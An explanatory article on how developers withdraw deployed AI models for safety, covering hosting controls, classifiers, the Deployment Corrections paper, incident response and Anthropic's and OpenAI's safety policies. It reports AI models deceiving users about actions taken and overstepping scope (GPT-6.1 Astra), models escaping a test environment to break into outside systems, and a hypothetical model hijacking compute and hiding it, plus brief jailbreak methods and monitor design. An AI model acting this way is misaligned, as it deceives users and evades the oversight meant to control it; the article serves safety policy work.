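# Withdrawing deployed AI models for safety reasons

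## What withdrawing a deployed AI model means

Withdrawing a deployed AI model means ending or suspending access to a model that its developer has already released. Developers' safety policies mostly call this de-deployment. Developers withdraw models that are causing harm or that they have come to think could cause it, and governments sometimes order them to. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of launching it in 2016. In 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, a model in wide use, and later restored it.

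### Models, weights and hosted services

Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that write text and increasingly operate other software by predicting one small piece of output after another. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. ChatGPT, by contrast, is an application that passes a user's words to a model and shows the reply. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT overnight and leave the application running, so people who never chose a particular model may barely notice a withdrawal.

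Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that users reach them only through servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. The weights never leave those servers. The path of a single request shows how much control this gives the developer.

When a programmer asks a hosted model to find a fault in her code, her software sends the text over the internet through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls on another), along with a key that identifies her account. A server uses the key to check that her account is in good standing and that the developer offers this model to customers like her. A routing system then looks up the model's name, which may point to one fixed version or to whichever version the developer currently prefers, and forwards the text to machines that run it. A filter may inspect the text before the model processes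 it, and a second filter may inspect the model's answer before it is sent back.

The developer can step in at each of these points. It can refuse the key, have the filter reject the request, point the model's name at an earlier version, or shut down the machines. If the requested model is blocked or gone, the developer can also send the request to a fallback model, and the programmer then gets an answer from a model she did not ask for. Where cloud companies sell the same model from their own data centres, the developer needs their cooperation to block access there too.

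*Deployment Corrections*, a paper by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines what a developer can do when a very dangerous model has reached users, or when a model already in use becomes very dangerous. Its first recommendation is that developers keep control over access to their models, which it treats as the condition for everything else. It excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same point when he postponed such a model in July 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

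### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Whether a model needs withdrawing depends on both what it can do and its safeguards, meaning everything that keeps it from causing harm in use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, added further protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop activity the user may not have authorised. It also restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to selected testers. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the weights includes it. Filters, monitoring and access limits are part of the hosted service, so a developer can tighten them quickly without changing the model, but they don't apply when someone runs a copy of the weights elsewhere.

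A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some classifiers read the model's internal activity instead. OpenAI has described a monitoring system in which detectors do this at every token (a word or part of a word) that the system samples. Because they run constantly, these detectors must use little computing power. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible rule for a single task, where a mistaken pause does little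 harm, but it is much harder to follow for a model with millions of users.

Classifiers block some legitimate requests and miss some harmful ones. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it tightened the cybersecurity safeguards and acknowledged that they might interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A filter loose enough to allow all of that work would presumably let some attackers through too.

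A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. The user might wrap a forbidden request in fiction, or break it into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer the model does give may be of no use to the attacker, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Because repeated attempts can succeed even when the model refuses most of them, developers rarely rely on refusals alone. A model can also become more dangerous after release, with its weights unchanged,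 if somebody finds a jailbreak that works reliably and publishes it.

### The forms of withdrawal, from mildest to most severe

The mildest response is to block some requests and leave the model running for everything else. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a security flaw, and that OpenAI's safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like offensive hacking. OpenAI set these blocks before launch, but a developer can also add such a block to a model already in use, and can remove it just as quickly by changing the filter's settings.

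Limiting who may use the model goes further, because some people lose access altogether. OpenAI again provides an example from launch. GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the published policy by which a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The rating marks a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In this case, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI therefore kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. For business customers, the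 model stays off until an administrator enables it, The Next Web reported. Such limits are easy to lift, and OpenAI planned from the start to let more security teams in.

A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Users keep a working service throughout, but the developer must have a recent version that lacks the fault. The developer can later reinstate the newer version, normally only after repairing it.

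In a suspension, access to the model stops for everyone, or for a whole class of users, and the developer intends to restore it. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example. Restoring access is technically simple as long as the weights and machines remain in place, but customers who have moved their work to a competitor's model in the meantime may not come back.

Retirement is the planned end of access to an older model. For example, OpenAI shut off its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, about six months after announcing the date. Developers intend retirement to be permanent, but a developer that still has the weights could return a retired model to service. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Reviving a model gets harder with time because the developer has to adapt it to new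 hardware and add current safeguards.

Deleting a model's weights is the only form of withdrawal that nobody can undo. Retraining on the same data would produce a similar model, not an identical one. Safety has seldom been the reason for deletion, and the best-known orders come from privacy law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Deletion works only if it covers every copy, and outsiders cannot easily check that a company has kept none.

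### Withdrawal for safety and retirement for cost or age

Most models that go out of service are retired for commercial reasons. A hosted model occupies expensive machines even when few people use it, and its developer usually has a newer one that does the same work better or more cheaply. Developers usually announce these retirements months ahead and advise customers on moving to a successor. A developer that believes a model is dangerous has little reason to keep it running that long.

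The announced reason may still be incomplete. Cost and safety often both favor withdrawal, because retiring an old model removes its risks and saves the expense of keeping its safeguards up to date. Companies also have an interest in how they describe the decision. Low usage sounds better in court than a belief that the model was harmful, and caution sounds better to legislators than financial losses.

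It is hard to tell whether OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 for safety reasons. The company said that very few users still chose the model, but it was also defending lawsuits from families who blamed conversations with GPT-4o for relatives' suicides. Software developers kept their access through the API, which suggests that safety was not the only reason, though it would also fit a concern limited to people who used the chatbot as a confidant. In such cases, the developer's conduct, especially how much notice it gave and which customers kept the model, is better evidence of its reasons than its announcement.

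### Deciding not to release a model: GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also find the fault before releasing the model. On September 28, 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

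The two faults compound each other. A user can tolerate an assistant that oversteps if it reports what it did, because the user can then repair the damage. This model both overstepped and gave unreliable reports, and its main attraction was that people could leave it to work alone. Any customer would want those faults fixed, so commercial judgement and caution again favoured the same decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) noted that the announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models.

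News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. NPR, carrying an Associated Press story, called it a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would turn to the safety of future, more capable models. Later events support Zeff's account, since OpenAI's next flagship, launched on November 17, was GPT-6.2 Astra. But the company did not abandon the whole 6.1 series. In October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with a section on avoiding deception of users.

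Scrapping a launch is far easier than withdrawing a model. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had built on it, so it did not have to give notice or provide a fallback model. Its evidence came entirely from internal tests, though, so it gave up whatever it would have learned from real use. The distinction is less clear when a developer releases a model in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and only later to paying ChatGPT users. Stopping after the first stage would have been a withdrawal for those organisations and a cancelled launch for everyone else.

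An unreleased model can still do harm because its developer keeps running it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI later said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that its internal models were running without them. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Jain describing the aim as safe development both within the company and after release. A week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, saying it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

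## Preparing to withdraw a model before releasing it

How quickly a developer can withdraw a released model depends largely on what it arranged before launch, including how it will contact customers, cloud companies and sometimes governments. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out those arrangements in *Deployment Corrections* in 2023. They define a deployment correction as any restriction on a model already in use, from banning one account to shutting the model down. They took their method from cybersecurity teams that respond to break-ins.

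### The four stages of a response

O'Brien, Ee and Williams divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer works out how the model could cause a catastrophe, decides which events will trigger a response, writes a plan and agrees on backups with customers. Monitoring means collecting data on the model's behaviour and use, investigating alerts and escalating serious ones. It needs logs from the first day, because investigators cannot examine traffic the developer did not record.

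Execution begins with containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and continues with remediation, which removes its cause. Suppose a user has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen from the model. The developer can close the account at once, but if the user has already shared the design, containment of that incident has failed. Restricting the model to a few approved customers can still prevent a repeat while engineers work on the cause. To do any of this quickly, the developer needs working controls, someone authorized to use them and a list of people to call.

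Recovery means deciding whether to restore the model, notifying customers and reviewing what went wrong. The developer should write its conditions for restoration before an incident, when no customers are pressing it to restore service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want "an extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

### What each correction needs in advance

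*Deployment Corrections* lists twenty corrections in five groups. It describes what each one does but only occasionally what it requires, so most of the requirements below are inferred from how hosted services work.

| Group | Correction | What the developer needs at release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular users or groups | Reliable identities and an appeal route |
| Users | Admit only approved users | A vetted list of critical customers |
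| Frequency | Cap the model's calls to outside tools | A running count and an adjustable limit |
| Frequency | Cap prompts | Metering for each account |
| Frequency | Cap end users | Figures from customers on who uses their applications |
| Frequency | Cap applications built on the model | A register of those applications |
| Capability | Shorten the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) | Customers whose software tolerates shorter inputs |
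| Capability | Reset sessions after a set number of exchanges | Control of conversation history |
| Capability | Limit fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) | A record of every fine-tuned version and the power to retract it |
| Capability | Filter outputs | A classifier already running on live traffic |
| Capability | Remove a dangerous ability | Staff and computing power for retraining, and tests for the ability |
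| Capability | Limit how many users one running copy serves | Control over which copy answers which request |
| Capability | Limit autonomy | A setting that lets the model answer but not act |
| Use | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Checks on who customers are and what they do |
| Use | Offer a narrower model | A specialised version, trained beforehand |
| Use | Limit tools such as web browsing | Separate permissions for each tool |
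| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market | Control over every host, and a fallback |
| Shutdown | Cut power to its machines | An agreement with the data-centre operator |
| Shutdown | Decommission it, destroying data or systems | A list of all copies, and evidence saved elsewhere |
| Shutdown | Bar its return until an independent review | A reviewer and criteria chosen in advance |

Developers can combine these measures. For example, a developer could cap prompts for most customers but exempt an emergency service it has already vetted. Retraining is much slower than tightening a filter or a cap because engineers must also check that the repair has caused no new faults. Retraining may only steer the model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

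Even a ban on one customer can go badly without preparation. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) that Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently because an automated system had flagged it by mistake. The company could appeal only through an online form.

### Detecting a fault in use

Testing before release misses some faults, and a model can become more capable afterwards if customers connect it to new tools. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore want developers to keep testing released models, scan live traffic, and take reports from users, outside researchers and the press. They give a hypothetical case in which a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, which suddenly makes software agents built on the model practical. Journalists later find that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country.

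The developer also has to decide beforehand how it will respond to an alert. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is clear evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Crossing it triggers an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the model and everyone else gets the previous generation. If thresholds are too low, staff start dismissing alerts as false alarms. The paper suggests a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

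The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists the records an investigator will need, including the time, the account, the prompt, the full answer, the model version, any tools the model used and an identifier that links events across services. Investigators need the full answer because rerunning the prompt may produce a different one.

CoSAI also advises copying evidence, including the weights, before containing an incident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, likewise puts preserving evidence first in the opening six hours. This advice delays containment if staff must copy the evidence by hand while a dangerous model keeps answering. A developer that logs continuously and stores a copy of every released version can follow the advice with little delay.

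### Authority to act, and rehearsals

The response plan should name who may restrict the model or shut it down, and who takes over when senior managers are unavailable. *Deployment Corrections* suggests basing this work in a security operations centre, a team that typically keeps watch around the clock.

Some decisions have to be automatic because harm can happen faster than people can respond. In 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen would be useless if a manager had to approve each block. But automatic rules catch only the faults that somebody anticipated, so staff also need the power to act when no threshold has been crossed. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line trigger a pause. Giving this many people the power makes it less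 likely that a real danger goes unanswered, but it also leads to more mistaken stops. A developer might let any analyst tighten a filter but allow only the duty manager to order a full shutdown.

In CoSAI's sample division of roles for taking a model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, engineers carry it out, lawyers advise, and the communications team is kept informed. Waiting for legal advice could delay a shutdown at night, so the lawyers should settle as many legal questions as possible when they approve the plan.

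Vague wording can also weaken a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down xAI's incident procedures for phrases such as "may" and "if we determine it is warranted", which leave the people on duty to debate whether to act in each incident.

CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, practical drills that measure response times, and larger simulations that test how staff escalate problems and notify regulators. Anthropic promised such exercises in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced. Drills need a realistic deadline. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes, according to a New York Times report that OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* (2026) summarises.

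### Contracts and cloud hosts

A developer that has promised customers uninterrupted service may break its contracts by withdrawing a model. *Deployment Corrections* recommends clauses that allow restrictions and shutdowns, require critical customers to keep a backup, and exempt safety emergencies from uptime guarantees. Without that exemption, penalties for lost service would push the developer to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

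Some agreements already give developers much of this freedom. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic suspend access without liability. The grounds include a risk to or attack on its services, a customer's breach of certain rules, and a legal bar on providing the service. The clause does not expressly mention a danger that the model itself poses to other people, although Anthropic might rely on other terms. OpenAI's services agreement, in a copy from June 2025, promises to email the account's registered address if an update materially reduces what the service can do. Customers whose software runs overnight may not see that email in time to respond.

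Cloud companies sell the same models under their own terms, so a customer may have to plan for two companies' decisions. Microsoft normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring an established model, but reserves the right to an emergency retirement with shorter notice if it finds compliance or security problems. Databricks, which resells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that those developers may retire their models sooner than its own policy provides.

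O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers to record who hosts each model and who holds its weights, and to require those partners to carry out withdrawal decisions. They also propose a shared playbook covering what each side can see and switch off, and when it must inform the other. In practice, the developer needs a staffed emergency contact at every host, because an ordinary support request might not be answered until morning.

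### Critical users and fallback models

Suddenly withdrawing a model can cause serious harm if an emergency service or electricity company has built it into its operations, and in some industries people could die. Most people would only be inconvenienced by losing a chatbot. Dependence grows as more organisations adopt a model for sensitive work, so withdrawal becomes hardest when a fault could do the most damage. The developer could also lose customers to competitors that took fewer precautions.

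*Deployment Corrections* suggests sorting customers into groups before release. In an emergency, the developer first contacts safety-critical customers directly, explains the problem and moves them to an agreed fallback. Commercial customers come next, and individual subscribers may need only an email and a public announcement. Refunds or service credits can reduce customers' financial losses, but a contract that protects the developer doesn't keep a customer's service running.

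An earlier model from the same developer is the obvious fallback, but often a weak one. It may share the fault, or its shorter context window may make customers' longest prompts fail. It also needs enough machines to take on the extra traffic. In some places no earlier version is running. Microsoft's government clouds usually offer a single version of each model and keep the old version for only 30 days after its successor appears. When a model retires, Microsoft automatically moves some commercial customers' software to a replacement, but customers with reserved capacity must move it themselves, and software stops working for those who have switched off automatic upgrades.

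Customers that use a model for critical work need a fallback that does not depend on the same family of models, such as ordinary software or trained staff. A review of AI security in critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026), calls for manual or reduced operation, coordination with suppliers and continuity of service, and warns that slow intervention can let a failure spread from one system to the next. Manual operation works only if the organisation has kept people who know how to do the job. O'Brien, Ee and Williams think that for some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the model's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

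### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook of suggested actions for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Manage*, the chapter on responding to risks, recommends that organisations have mechanisms and clear responsibilities for switching off systems that do not perform as intended. It advises that deactivation may be necessary when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, when a fix is beyond its capacity or would not meet legal standards, or when no fix can arrive in time.

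NIST suggests that organisations regularly review their thresholds and backup plans, work out who else a shutdown would affect, and set criteria for bringing a system back. It also advises them to preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and to keep components that cannot meet the criteria for return. The most drastic form of decommissioning in *Deployment Corrections* destroys the model and its data, which could conflict with this advice unless the evidence is saved first. NIST also advises organisations that rely on another company's AI for essential work to check their contingency arrangements and stop using systems that exceed their risk tolerance.

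NIST is revising its framework and describes the suggestions in it as voluntary and not a checklist. The chapter on managing risk proposes no numerical thresholds or deadlines, so an organisation could follow all the guidance and still take a day to switch off a model.

Guidance specific to AI incidents is still developing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks for developers, the companies that use their models, and regulators. CoSAI's framework covers much of what those playbooks would need, but mainly for systems under attack, so it leaves out many cases where the model itself is at fault. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and notes that very little existing work covers what to do once control is lost. Somani, Friedman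 and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to help protect model weights. If weights are stolen, a copy could keep running after the developer shuts down its own service.

### An emergency shutdown, hour by hour

A hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections* shows what takes time when withdrawing a model. Model D, a hosted model with internet access, has been public for a week. A user has asked one running copy to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, that copy breaks into the channel carrying other customers' requests, replaces those requests with pieces of its own task and reads the results. From 1 to 2 a.m., about 15% of requests return irrelevant answers.

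The developer has set an automatic limit that closes access to everyone except a list of essential customers if users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about one in ten of the irrelevant answers, because the rest go to software. If the limit counts all answers, a fault affecting 15% of requests can add at most 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% to the total, half the limit. By 3 a.m. the fault affects 30% of requests and can add 3%, provided that everyone who sees a bad answer reports it. Ordinary complaints might trip the limit a little sooner, but the developer could still lose most of two hours. A limit based only on answers that people see would react much faster, though the smaller samples would cause more false alarms.

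Once the limit trips, the security team studies the strange answers and finds that they all concern biology. Staff call a few customers, who confirm that they sent no such requests. This takes until 5 a.m. Meanwhile, the essential customers still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. The developer kept their access on to avoid interrupting their service, which exposed them to the fault for longer than anyone else. Moving them to a fallback at 3 a.m. would have avoided this.

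A playbook can allow the team leader to order an emergency shutdown without executive approval. Otherwise, if a model needs to be shut down at 5 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, it will keep running until one of them answers the phone.

In the paper's scenario, the team alerts the companies that supply the computing power. Suppose two cloud companies also sell Model D from their own servers. The developer's shutdown does not affect those copies, so its staff must contact each host, explain the emergency and wait while the host blocks the model in every region. This might take minutes with an agreed procedure and a staffed emergency line, but through ordinary support it could take until the working day begins. Customers who have to move their own software off the model may not see the warning until then.

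The last delay in the scenario is the longest. The developer will not replace Model D with an earlier model until it knows whether that model would also seize computing power and hide what it was doing, and the tests for such behaviour do not yet exist. Checking the intended fallback before release would have caught any faults the developer already knew to look for, but probably not this one. Customers may wait days or weeks for a replacement, and those with critical services have to run them on whatever backup they arranged elsewhere.

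## Checking what developers' safety policies promise

A developer can have all these arrangements in place and still hesitate to use them. Its safety framework is the main public evidence of when it has committed to act. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks as of December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them.

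The nine have less in common than they appear to, because "deployment" can mean either releasing a model or keeping one in service. A company that promises not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards has clearly promised not to launch it without them. Whether it must also withdraw the model if the safeguards fail a year later depends on the rest of the text. Among the halting clauses that METR quotes, only Anthropic's described removing a model from service and replacing it with another. Anthropic dropped that clause less than three months later.

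### Anthropic's promise to de-deploy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Every model had to meet ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic's tests could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

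The removal clause applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately. The company would start with interim measures that gave the same assurance. It might block some responses, send requests in a dangerous field to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. Among adequate measures, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model and replace it" with one below the threshold. It could redeploy the original once that model met the ASL-3 deployment standard.

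Anthropic's last resort was instead to delete weights that it could not protect well enough. Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop a thief from copying the weights off the company's servers. Before deleting the weights, Anthropic could move them to an isolated network used for nothing else. The deletion clause was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and both were in force for about three months.

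Version 2.2 covered existing models as well as new ones. Suppose Anthropic had released a model in January under ASL-2. By July, the model would have been due for a full round of new tests, because the policy required them once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting methods had accumulated. A fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, also triggered full tests, and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order them earlier. If Anthropic could no longer show that the model fell short of the weapons threshold, the model would need ASL-3 safeguards at once, and the removal clause would apply unless the company could provide them or an adequate substitute.

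The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approved interim measures together. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they did not need either body's consent. Once a year an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures. The review did not cover outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the required approvals had been given without assessing whether the model should have stayed in use.

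Anthropic set no deadline for removal beyond acting "promptly", and no limit on how long an interim measure could stand in for the full safeguards. Without a deadline, outsiders cannot easily show that a company has broken its word, and nobody could identify a three-day delay in removing a model. By contrast, Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, and on a page that records the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round three days late.

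The promise also had an exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the total danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk openly and press the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Anthropic confined the exception in 2023 to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe, and broadened it in the second version of the policy in 2024.

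### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer includes the removal clause or the promise to delete poorly protected weights. It also drops the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic now separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Whatever its competitors did, it would keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommended that the industry do more, including that developers of more dangerous models make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. But it would not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

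Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

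Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. Declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. These decisions also left much room for judgement. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite abolished that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

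Anthropic's change to the threshold is better evidence that the old trigger was vague than that the company was avoiding it, though a sceptic could say that the change came just as its models approached the threshold. The company already had the security measures that the old threshold called for. It had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which overlapped with much of the analysis it would have had to produce.

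Competition is a much stronger reason not to pause research than not to withdraw a released model. A developer that stops training can lose its place at the frontier, while one that replaces a public model with its predecessor loses revenue and perhaps customers, but its researchers can keep working on the next model. Withdrawal may achieve little if competitors sell something equally dangerous (a question of marginal risk), but that depends on the case and doesn't justify ruling it out in advance. Anthropic could have given up its promise to pause and kept its promise to de-deploy, and in version 3.0 it gives no separate reason for dropping the promise to de-deploy.

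Critics focused on the pause. Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the rewrite because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulators, and that Anthropic will not provoke the same reaction if it admits in a report that the risk is high and defends the release anyway. They also note that many people had believed the old promise was binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that some of them now trust the company less. Other developers had copied Anthropic's framework and might weaken theirs without offering anything in return. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

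On reflection they were mildly in favour of the change. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they expected that if it left the promise in place and then used its escape clause, it would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that the company would not keep. That is a reasonable defence of dropping an expensive pause. It is less convincing for a clause that let Anthropic try filters first and an older model second, because Anthropic could probably have afforded to honour it.

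Anthropic partly answered the complaint in April, when it added in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where the policy did not require it. The company said this clarified a freedom it already had. The sentence remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and is the ninth version in under three years. The revisions between the two versions mostly concerned outside review and the definitions of thresholds, and none of them restored the removal clause. The sentence specifies no conditions that would require a pause, so Anthropic could keep its promise by considering one and deciding against it.

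Version 3.4 contains firmer promises to delay development and deployment, but they depend on what competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Another applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means, roughly, able to do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of AI progress. These promises would hardly apply to an ordinary model that turned out, after a year in service, to be easier to misuse than Anthropic had thought.

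The new policy is better in one respect for models already in service, because Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether it believes their benefits justify their risks. Under version 2.2, an existing model got another full examination only if it met a testing condition or the responsible scaling officer asked for one. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve a Risk Report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. But Anthropic has not written down what happens if it concludes in a report that a model's benefits do not justify its risks. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its unconditional commitments.

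### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has published two overlapping documents. The older is the *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, which sets two capability thresholds. A model rated High could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced those risks. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development. Under a rule quoted by METR, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

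OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to follow the advice and can accept any remaining risk, while a board committee oversees these decisions. The halting rules that METR quotes cover launches and training and contain no step for removing a model that customers already use.

OpenAI wrote its newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks that the company calls systemic, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. After release, the company monitors use, and a response team investigates incidents and, if necessary, contains them under an internal plan. Containment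 could presumably include a shutdown, but OpenAI does not say when it would order one. It does list being unable to shut a model down among the risks it assesses.

The framework comes close to setting a trigger for withdrawal. For each model OpenAI approves, it records why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. If one of those conditions arose, it would be natural to ask whether the model should stay in service. For models under EU law, though, OpenAI promises only to complete a new risk assessment and update the model's report as appropriate.

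Older models get less scrutiny. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its "most capable" models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. A serious incident can still prompt a new assessment of an older model, but a gradual change in what attackers can do with it might not.

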